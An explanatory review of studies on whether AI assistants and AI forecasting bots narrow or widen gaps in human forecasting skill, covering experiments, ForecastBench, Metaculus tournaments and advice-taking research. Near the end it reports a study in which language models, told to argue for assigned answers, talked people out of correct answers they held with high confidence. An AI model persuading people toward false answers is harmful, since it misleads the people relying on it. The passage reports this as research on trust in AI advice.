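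This kind of levelling would not show up in the skill comparison. The assistant mainly helps whoever knows nothing about a particular question, and that may be a different person each time. Someone who follows currency markets could know nothing about Mediterranean migration and need the assistant only for questions on that subject.

The researchers found no significant difference between how much the assistants helped on easy questions and on hard ones. The hard questions were the ones about migrants and Bitcoin, which some members of the control group had rated hardest. When the researchers dropped the Bitcoin question, the noisy assistant helped significantly less on the one remaining hard question than on the easy ones.

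### A pilot that sorted people by how they used the AI

A much smaller experiment found very large differences between users. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited adults in Berkeley, California, by flyer. The main study had 78 participants in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had one of four language models, ranging from two small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team got 10 questions drawn at random from 30 on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The questions covered economics, international relations and business, and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Teammates talked to one another but entered their own forecasts.

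Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they used it. Automators mostly adopted the model's answer, Validators used it to check a guess they had already made, and Cyborgs went back and forth with it, adding their own reasoning. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators (deferred to the AI) | 24 | 10.4 |
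| Validators (checked a prior guess) | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs (went back and forth) | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's price | | 3.5 |
| Always answering 50 percent | | 25.0 |

At face value, AI assistance amplified differences in judgment quality. Using the same kinds of AI system, nine people nearly matched the market, while nine others did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question.

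Ming assigned people to have AI or not, but did not assign how they used it. The average score works out at 13.6 for the 42 people with AI and 14.7 for those without, so access alone made little difference on average. Even the weakest model scored 7.1 by itself, so all 42 would probably have done much better by copying the models exactly, and the Automators can't have copied very faithfully.

The Validators' result is the hardest to explain. In the averaging model, someone who asks a leading question and hears their own estimate repeated stays at about 14.7. The Validators scored 31.7, which corresponds to a typical miss of 56 percentage points, on questions where the market was nearly always on the right side. Conversations with the AI would have had to make them confident in wrong answers. Ming thinks they used the AI to reinforce their existing reasoning when they should have challenged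 it. *The Double-Edged Mind*, which reports an experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions, also links chatbots to stronger confirmation-seeking. But there were only nine Validators, too few to settle the matter, and the confidence interval for their score runs from 20.6 to 42.7.

#### Ability with and without the AI

Ming gave participants two tests of general reasoning and questionnaires on traits such as curiosity. Among people without AI, those with higher reasoning scores made smaller errors (correlations of about −0.45), as did those with more intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that one might be wrong (−0.66). Among people with AI, the correlations between reasoning scores and error were only −0.10 and −0.08. The best predictor was perspective-taking, the habit of considering how things look to others (−0.32).

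Ming's explanation is that the AI sets a minimum level of performance, so raw ability stops mattering and the ability to work with the AI matters instead. The averaging model similarly explains why raw ability would matter less. If a person moves most of the way to the AI's answer, little of their own error remains, so their ability has little effect on their score. This would narrow the gap due to reasoning ability while creating a new one due to skill in using AI.

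The evidence for it is weak. With groups this small, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between correlations of −0.45 and −0.10 about one time in ten, even if all participants were independent. The Cyborgs also scored 1.5 and 1.7 standard deviations higher on the reasoning tests than the other people with AI, which seems to conflict with Ming's conclusion that ability did not predict who succeeded with AI. Both results can be true if the Validators, who had the worst forecasting scores, had higher ability than the Automators, but Ming compares the Cyborgs' traits only with those of everyone else combined.

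#### How far to trust the scores

Teammates discussed the same questions, often with the same model, so their forecasts were not independent, but Ming's statistics treat them as if they were. The nine Cyborgs could have come from as few as three teams, in which case the result might mostly reflect three good conversations or three easy sets of questions.

Ming also classified the styles afterwards, from records of how people had worked. Knowing the outcome can bias such a classification, because an exchange that led to a good forecast is easy to describe as real reasoning. Ming does not say whether the person classifying the styles knew the scores. Ming calls the comparisons between styles descriptive and does not claim that style caused the differences in accuracy.

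The scores vary surprisingly little. The confidence interval for people without AI runs from 14.4 to 15.0, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points among 35 people. Yet if two people are each 80 percent sure on ten questions and one of them gets a single extra question wrong, their scores differ by 6 points. Ming notes that the low variance inflates some of the effect sizes, but does not explain why the variance is so low. One participant also had a Brier score below zero, which is impossible for an average of squares. Ming excluded that person, but other scores may also have been miscalculated.

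The Cyborgs' average of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, a difference within the margin of error, although Ming says they matched or exceeded the market. More importantly, the pilot did not fix when people forecast relative to when Ming recorded the market price. Someone who forecasts later has more news, and someone who looks up the price can copy it, as GPT-4.5 appeared to do when Bastani and colleagues supplied market prices. The teams also answered different sets of ten questions, whereas the four models answered all 30. Ming plans a larger replication that will fix the timing and, where possible, assign people to a style.

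In a side experiment, 30 other people worked with a small model that asked questions and never gave answers. Those who would have deferred had nothing to copy and scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Nine of the 30 (30 percent) were Cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 (21 percent) in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance. Users disliked this model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10. If the scoring result held up, it would mean that the Automators had gained from having a number to copy, and that an aid built to make people think would remove this benefit.

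### Investors and analysts

Finance offers the clearest example of an assistant making forecasts worse. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, report an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) explains that participants saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the forecast in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone made a second forecast.

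People who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

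The experiment had 300 participants, so it is good evidence that ChatGPT made forecasts of Nvidia's share price more optimistic. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because all 300 forecast the same number. If the price had risen sharply that month, the ChatGPT users would have looked more accurate. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) give further reason to expect the optimism. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, they found that language models extend past trends too far when they forecast returns, although individual shares tend to reverse. The models were also too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow. Executives looking at a steeply rising chart would have received advice with these faults, and it would have been much the same for all of them.

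The reports of the experiment do not break down the results by forecasting skill. The first forecasts couldn't have been used to measure skill reliably anyway, because the accuracy of one guess about one share is mostly luck.

#### A trial in which knowledgeable investors gained more

Another investor experiment did compare people by expertise, and it points towards AI widening the gap between them. Muhn (2024) registered the trial, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*, for people with more and less financial knowledge. Participants would read either the transcript of a company's earnings call, in which managers discuss results with investors, or an AI summary written for experts or non-experts. They would then predict whether earnings would rise the next year. Muhn planned to recruit 1,800 people for the first experiment and 400 for the second.

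Compared with raw transcripts, summaries matched to the reader's level improved the accuracy of earnings forecasts by 18 percent for sophisticated investors and 7 percent for unsophisticated ones. These figures are second-hand, from LeCompte's summary in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, and appear to come from *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality*, a December 2024 paper by Kim, Kim, Muhn, Nikolaev and So. MIT News relays a TechCrunch report, apparently about the same research, that investors who used the summaries also earned higher returns.

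The unsophisticated group probably gained less in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms. If the figures are reductions in average error, it could have gained as many points as the other group only if its error had started more than two and a half times as large. That is very unlikely on this task, where anyone can get an error of 0.5 by choosing the middle of the scale.

Someone reading a summary still has to work out what the managers' remarks mean for next year's earnings, and financial knowledge makes that easier. By contrast, the assistants in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial would give an estimate to anyone who asked. The two groups of investors also read different summaries, so the technical version may have contained more useful information than the simple one.

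The scoring rule also complicates the comparison. According to Muhn's registration, each answer is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its error is the absolute difference from the outcome. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that earnings have a 60 percent chance of rising expects an error of 0.48 if they answer honestly and 0.40 if they claim to be certain. Summaries that led sophisticated investors to give more extreme answers, without making them better informed, could therefore have raised their measured accuracy. The trial also sorted people by what they knew about finance, which is only a rough proxy for how well they forecast.

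#### Analysts with too much to read

When professional analysts used AI aids in their everyday work, the effect depended on how busy they were. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied what happened after the data company FactSet added an AI assistant called Mercury to its platform in December 2023. It compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other platforms, before and after the launch, using 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered.

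After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26 percent more distinct sources, covered 24 percent more topics and came out sooner after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became less accurate on average relative to those in other reports. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day, and was weak or absent among the rest.

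Xue and colleagues argue that the assistant made information easy to get while analysts' attention stayed limited. To test this, they trained a statistical model to predict earnings from the same reports, company data and recent consensus forecasts. The model's accuracy didn't fall for the FactSet reports, even where the busy analysts' accuracy did, so the information had not got worse.

If this is right, an aid that returns more material widens the gap between people who have time to read it and people who don't. That gap would not simply follow skill, because an excellent analyst covering thirty companies might lose more than a mediocre one covering five. The evidence is observational, though. The researchers saw which reports cited FactSet but not who used Mercury, and they did not split analysts by their earlier accuracy.

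### Predicting which studies will replicate

Researchers have also put people and algorithms in the same prediction market, so that the market's price reflects both. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, did this for 30 published social science findings, five from each of six fields. Other teams had already tried to replicate the findings but had not yet published the outcomes.

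The algorithms were trading programs, not chat assistants, and nobody consulted them. They were trained on 402 earlier replications, using features such as a paper's statistics and its authors' records. They bought contracts alongside 97 human researchers in 12-hour markets in April 2023, and the closing price served as the forecast. The table shows the average distance between that price and the outcome.

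| Field | People alone | Algorithms alone | People and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.452 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| Marketing | not run | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Political science | not run | 0.480 | 0.386 |
| Education | not run | 0.458 | 0.488 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets matched or beat the algorithms in most fields, but the margin is small. Across the six fields, the average error was 0.454 for the mixed markets and 0.470 for the algorithms. Pricing everything at 50 cents would give an error of 0.5. In the three fields where people also traded without the algorithms, their average error was slightly lower than that of the mixed markets, at 0.443 against 0.453.

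The algorithms were little help. On their own, they priced all 30 findings as more likely than not to replicate, and 17 did. People changed the prices a good deal, but the mixed markets' final prices were on the right side of 50% for only 16 findings. Each of the six fields had only five findings, and in four fields a single different replication result would have reversed the ranking of the mixed markets and the algorithms.

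The design treats AI as one more participant in the market and leaves people's own estimates alone. That should preserve more independent judgment than private advice does, although traders can see the live price and follow it, as some reported doing. Because the result is one price for the whole market, the design doesn't measure whether algorithms help weaker human traders more than stronger ones.

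Other research on combining human and machine forecasts predates chat assistants or concerns routine business quantities. *AI-augmented predictions* describes SAGE, a system from a US intelligence competition that combined human and statistical forecasts and outperformed people alone. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a retail field experiment in which automated demand forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, while human adjustments improved accuracy in more stable conditions over longer horizons.

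### Experienced forecasters

The people in these experiments were Prolific workers, Berkeley students and residents, executives and academics, and almost none were proven forecasters. In their August 2026 survey of AI forecasting, Xu and colleagues cite only two experiments on people who forecast with an assistant, apparently Schoenegger and colleagues' trial and Ming's pilot. Only Schoenegger and colleagues sorted people by forecasting skill, using three questions. Ming's pilot sorted them by personality and reasoning ability, and the earnings-call trial by financial knowledge.

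Spiro offers indirect evidence about stronger forecasters. Besides measuring how similar the models' errors are, Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had picked up the models' biases, and found none. This was a natural experiment without random assignment, and Spiro could not attribute any change in the forecasts, or the lack of one, to AI use. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually experienced and careful about their probabilities. Spiro therefore recommends a randomised trial that gives only some forecasters AI assistance.

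Until someone runs such a test, the result can be read in two ways. Experienced forecasters may have ignored the AI, in which case weaker forecasters who used it would have been narrowing the gap. Or experienced forecasters may have used it and corrected its mistakes, which would have made them more accurate too and left weaker forecasters with a larger gap to close.

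## Live tournaments: AI forecasters against the best people

Whether copying an AI's forecast helps or hurts someone depends on whether the AI is more accurate than they are. The assistants in Schoenegger and colleagues' 2023 trial could not search the web. AI forecasters have since gone from well behind the best people to roughly level with them, so many more people could now gain from copying them.

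In the averaging model, an AI as accurate as the strong forecaster could help that person halve their error to 0.005. The weak forecaster should now give the AI a weight of 0.9, which cuts their error from 0.090 to 0.009, slightly below the 0.010 they would get by copying the AI. The gap shrinks from 0.080 to 0.004.

The best test of whether real AI forecasters are this good is to have them predict events that have not happened yet. Many earlier claims of parity came from backtests, in which an AI system forecasts past events while researchers try to hide the outcomes from it. In one backtest, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, but about 1.65 percent of the system's search results leaked later information. Metaculus, which runs live tournaments, does not accept backtests as proof of parity.

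### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is an ongoing benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on future events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, half the questions are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. For market questions, forecasters see the platform's probability, or market price, from ten days before their forecasts are due.

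The comparison includes little human data. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Some AI systems had results on about 3,000. Because people and AI systems answered different questions, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's own Brier score. A forecaster who does as well as the market therefore gets zero, and a negative score means they beat it.

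### The finding of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent articles and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. When the institute tested for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41. The entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it, since a real difference could be too small for the data to show.

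AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July a preliminary table for those questions ranked 17 submissions above the superforecasters. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on dataset questions because answering them mostly involves looking up data and past frequencies. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, and Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above superforecasters on those.

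According to Dominus's figures for August, Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 Brier points, compared with 0.017 for the superforecasters. This 0.005 lead is far too small to separate from luck when one side has only 57 resolved questions.

### The age of the human baseline

In July, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although they normally discuss and revise them.

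Using old forecasts doesn't automatically favour the AI systems, because the adjustment scores each side relative to the difficulty of its own questions. But the adjustment could be wrong. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better against the market when the market is uncertain, which could cause an error, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their score by only about 0.0006. Another problem is that superforecasters in 2026 can use AI too, and nobody measured that in 2024.

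The objection that the human forecasters worked alone matters more to an organisation than to an individual. Forecasters who worked alone are a reasonable comparison for a person deciding by themselves whether to copy an AI forecast, but an organisation that could hire a team of superforecasters needs to know how the AI compares with the team.

The institute had already acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the data are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

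### Copying the market price

Since every forecaster sees a market price, an AI system could score well by repeating it. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged in August would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index, the benchmark's published scale, where higher is better and always answering 50 percent scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying the price.

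Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests. The test is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate (Brier score 0.077) than the older price shown in the questions (0.084). Some of the 442 may have copied that older price.

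Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) also saw the displayed price, but copying it can't explain their scores. Each beat the market when tested alone, without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had named both before the analysis. That is true of the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's comparison group, but doubtful for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well on much the same data.

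When an event has an active prediction market, a person can therefore get a better probability by copying the market price than by copying most AI systems. An AI forecaster is more useful for events without a market, but its accuracy on market questions is weaker evidence of its accuracy on those events.

Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did no better than the market. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters gave a cut a 100 percent chance, the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90. But the Fed decides on rates about eight times a year, so the test covers 14 decisions at most. Forecasting 100 percent instead of 92 for an outcome that happens improves the Brier score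 on that decision by only 0.0064.

### FutureEval

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares AI forecasters, or bots, with ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on its site. In spring 2026, the professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions and had three days for each. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone does not apply. Metaculus hid these forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the choice, and then compared the two teams' pooled forecasts.

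The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability, for example 61 percent where the bots gave 50.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Extra probability the professionals gave to the outcome |
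|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94 percent of the time. The improvement since spring was also too small to be significant. The large change came between mid-2025 and early 2026.

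The best individuals were still ahead of the best individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. With so many people and bots in one ranking, some will be in the wrong order by chance.

The bots had a slight timing advantage because they forecast during the last hour and a half before the professionals' questions closed and could use fresher news. Metaculus notes that the professionals use language models too, so the tournament may compare bots with people who already have AI help, and it can't show how much that help adds. All the spring questions resolved within months, so the results provide little evidence about long-range forecasts.

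A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and teams of 30 or more did worse. This matches the pooled-forecast calculation for forecasters who share errors, since a weak bot adds its own mistakes without cancelling many of the others'. An organisation that pooled the answers its staff got from their own AI systems could have the same problem. But the bots are not a sample of ordinary users. In spring, Metaculus itself ran 65 of them with a single prompt to compare models, some of which were far from the newest.

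### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament of about 50 questions in which people and bots compete directly. Astral Codex Ten reported that in spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI forecaster from the company Preseen came third. An AI won the Cup for the first time that summer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

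On 20 August, shortly before the end of the season, a bot called laertes was leading the Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, and de Neufville likens its results to exhibition matches, because fifty questions leave a lot to luck and the winner of one season may not be its most accurate forecaster.

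### Who would gain by copying

Most people would now forecast better by copying a good AI forecaster than by relying on their own judgment. On ForecastBench, the median member of the public once ranked second, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as AI systems moved ahead.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a simple bot run by Metaculus, which searches for news and runs a standard prompt several times, came 33rd among 1,130 people. Most of those people answered too few questions to compete, and the bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. A typical committed hobbyist would therefore have done slightly worse by copying this bot, while most casual forecasters would probably have done better. Copying one of the ten best bots would help nearly everyone below the professionals.

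This favours a narrower gap, since the weakest forecasters have the most to gain. But the benefit depends on whether they copy the AI's forecasts, and in Ming's pilot people with AI did much worse than the models alone.

#### The venture tournament

Business predictions show a similar pattern. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and 19 AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. Everyone read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The researchers collected and registered all the predictions within three days in autumn 2025, while fundraising was still under way, so nobody could know the outcome. The models compared every pair of projects, 346 managers together covered the same pairs, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects.

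| | Pairs in the right order | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 79% | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 67% | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 56% | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 52% | 0.04 |
| Guessing | 50% | 0 |

Neither pooled judgments from many people or AI models nor teams of people and AI beat the best AI model. This result needs explaining because, in the averaging model, a strong forecaster always gains by combining their estimate with an independent AI forecast at the right weight.

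People's errors may have been too large and too similar to the model's for combining the two to help. An equal average of the best investor's ranking and Gemini's would beat Gemini's alone only if the two rankings correlated below about 0.3. Correlations between the investors' rankings and the top models' ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.5, even the best possible weighting would raise the 0.74 to only about 0.75. A better judge than these investors might still have added something.

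The researchers also picked the best model after seeing the results, and nobody could have known beforehand which model to copy. Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking despite strong scores on general benchmarks, and one small Gemma model beat a larger one from the same family. With only 30 projects, some of this is luck. The difference between Gemini and the best investor was only borderline significant (p = 0.063). The investors also couldn't do research, because they worked on paper and on camera without any search tool, whereas an investor could normally phone the founders.

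### Similar models, very different results

Copying narrows the gap only if people copy answers of similar quality, and bots built on the same model differ a lot. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best GPT-5 bots beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points a question, according to Metaculus. The professionals and the ten best bots were 0.26 points apart in the following summer's head-to-head score, which uses nearly the same scale, so builders' choices made a difference about 20 to 40 times as large. This somewhat overstates the effect of those choices, because the five best bots were partly lucky.

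Smaller choices, such as how long a model reasons, also affect its forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 twice with the same prompt and news source. The version set to reason for longer averaged 11.3 points and the standard one 4.6. The longer-reasoning version also scored higher in each of the seven other pairs Metaculus tested. Someone who never changes a chatbot's default setting might get noticeably worse forecasts than someone who sets the same product to reason for longer.

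*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 people who had won prizes with forecasting bots. Their ranks ranged from the top 5 to the top 50. Because the study included only prize winners, the range among everyone who tries must be wider.

One builder in the top five put most of the effort into research. On a question about how many places a website would list as "Freedom Cities", the bot took a screenshot of the site's map and counted 29 dots. It found that the page had last changed in 2022, then learned from LinkedIn that its author had left the organisation at about that time. It concluded that an update was unlikely and gave 29 a 90 percent probability. The builder then added this case to the bot's instructions as an example for later questions.

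Elaborate methods for combining forecasts often did not help. One builder generated 54 predictions for each question, using six bots and layers of low, middle and high scenarios. Another weighted eight predictions by the models' stated confidence and adjusted the weights by hand. Both systems were among the less competitive. The builder in the top five said that every attempt at "something fancy" had done worse than leaving the model alone.

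Forecasting experience did not clearly help people build a good bot. Nine of the interviewees had it and five did not, and the typical rank in both groups was in the top 20. Two builders in the top ten had never forecast before. The sample is tiny and includes only winners, so it could miss a real advantage. Still, the result fits Ming's suggestion that skill with AI is partly separate from skill at the task.

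The mistakes the builders described could easily happen to someone typing questions into a chatbot. One bot misread a foreign-language website. Another got the year wrong and treated a future date as past. A third forecast that Google's share price was almost certain to rise above a given level, because it had been above that level before. One builder found a bug that sometimes garbled the instructions to the models, which still gave plausible but probably much worse answers.

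Even these builders had trouble telling whether a change improved their bot. Only two described testing it on past questions, and one of them said a useful test took at least 30 to 100 questions, at about a dollar each. Most read the bot's output and relied on intuition. The builders were competing for prize money and later learned how every question turned out. Someone who asks a chatbot about one election gets a single outcome, which is too little to show whether they asked the question well.

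## Experiments on who follows AI advice and how far

An accurate AI forecaster helps only the people who move towards its answer. In the averaging model, the gap narrows if the weaker forecaster follows the AI about as far as the stronger one, and it narrows more if the weaker one follows further. Both also need to tell good advice from bad, because someone who accepts the two equally readily will repeat the AI's worst mistakes. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how far people follow AI advice and how well they judge when to follow it, though mostly with tasks other than forecasting.

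### Measuring how far people move

Experimenters usually ask for a first estimate, show the advice and then ask for a revised estimate. Weight on advice is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 30 percent, sees an AI forecast of 70 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance to the forecast, which is a weight of 0.5. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a person who starts at 68, sees 70 and moves to 75 has a weight of 3.5. Researchers therefore often drop such cases or cap the weight at 1. Advice that matches a person's estimate may also make them surer of it without changing the number, which the measure doesn't capture.

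*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports an experiment in which 69 people, taking part as a university course assignment, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They believed that the advice came from a company AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers beforehand. When one source advised alone, participants gave its advice a weight of 0.65 for the company AI, 0.55 for the personal AI and 0.55 for the human expert. Each source advised alone in only two rounds, and the confidence interval for the company AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79, so the differences between the sources could easily be chance.

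The researchers got these weights by fitting a single weight to everyone's revisions, which gives the most influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate. Calculating each person's weight separately and averaging the results gave only 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44. People apparently moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was further from their own estimate. That favours levelling, because a weak forecaster will usually be further from good advice than a strong one.

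The lower figures also make harm to strong forecasters less likely. In the model's example, a weight of 0.4 cuts the strong forecaster's error from 0.0100 to 0.0072 and the gap from 0.080 to 0.029.

When both AI systems gave advice, people gave a weight of 0.37 to the company AI, 0.28 to the personal AI, and 0.35 to their own estimate. They gave their own estimate the same weight when only the company AI advised them, so the personal AI's weight seems to have come from the company AI's share.

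In other rounds, participants could get the personal AI's number only by typing a code before a timer ran out. They got it in 51 percent of rounds with a four-character code and in 20 percent of rounds with a ten-character code and an eight-second limit. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never got the advice and three got it every time. Small obstacles can therefore split people into regular users and non-users, and the non-users' weight on advice is zero however good the AI is.

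### Recommendations without reasons

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested how people use an AI recommendation that comes with no probability or explanation. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the advice.) They gave 377 American adults the photograph task from Caplin and colleagues' experiment, in which people estimate the chance that the person pictured is over 21. After each estimate, participants saw an AI message that read only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and they could then revise their answer.

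Participants left their estimate unchanged 78.6 percent of the time. Often this was reasonable, since someone who is already 90 percent sure has little reason to move when the AI agrees. Participants moved furthest when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10 percent or less raised it from 2.5 to 31.8 percent on average when the AI gave that answer. Those who had leaned only slightly against the AI's answer moved by about 8 points.

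One model the researchers fitted to these revisions gives something close to a weight on advice. In that model, people treated "over 21" as if it meant 85 percent and moved 30 percent of the way there. They treated "under 21" as 14 percent and moved 23 percent of the way.

Nearly everyone gave the AI's advice too little weight. The AI was right about 76.3 percent of the photographs. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50 percent for 61.8 percent of the photographs before the advice and 66.2 percent after it, less than a third of the improvement they would have made by copying the AI. The AI was more accurate than 98 percent of participants before they saw its advice and 91 percent afterwards.

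The more accurate and less accurate halves of the participants revised their answers in the same general pattern. The two halves may not have moved equally far, but there is no sign that the less accurate half ignored the AI. Thirty-two people never changed an answer. Their unaided answers were right 61.1 percent of the time, against 61.8 percent for everyone else, so not revising was not a sign of skill. It left them behind people who had started out about as accurate.

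The researchers told a random half of the participants how accurate the AI was and that it did better than most people. This made no significant difference to their final accuracy. At the end, the informed group believed the AI had been right 68 percent of the time and the others 67 percent, both well below its actual accuracy. Publishing an AI forecaster's record may therefore do little to make people follow it.

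### Advisers that were always wrong

A chat assistant can argue for its answer, and people follow it much more readily. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants answered all the questions, said how sure they were and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false.

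The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer. "Feedback" means the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, feedback | 95% | 61% |
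| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of a correct answer, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of a correct answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to discount an adviser that kept getting things wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who got none. Across the groups without feedback, advisers flipped 89 percent of the answers that people were unsure of and 44 percent of the correct answers that they had been about 95 percent sure of.

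People who use forecasting aids are more like the group without feedback, because they may wait months to learn what happened, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a probability was. In the averaging model's example, the weak forecaster would need roughly 100 resolved questions before the difference between their Brier score and the AI's reached twice its standard error.

Jones and colleagues also found that trust in the language model was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, participants sided with the model in 83 percent of their first disagreements with it, compared with 50 percent when the adviser was another participant. A good record increased trust in the model only slightly, so people mainly had to learn when not to trust it.

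#### Confidence and skill

In all four experiments, people who were less sure of an answer were more likely to give it up. This narrows gaps in accuracy if the unsure people are also the inaccurate ones. On these questions they often weren't, because 45 percent of the answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that tend to mislead people, so confidence is probably a better guide to accuracy in ordinary forecasting. Still, the people who most need an AI's correction may be those who are confidently wrong, and they are harder to persuade.

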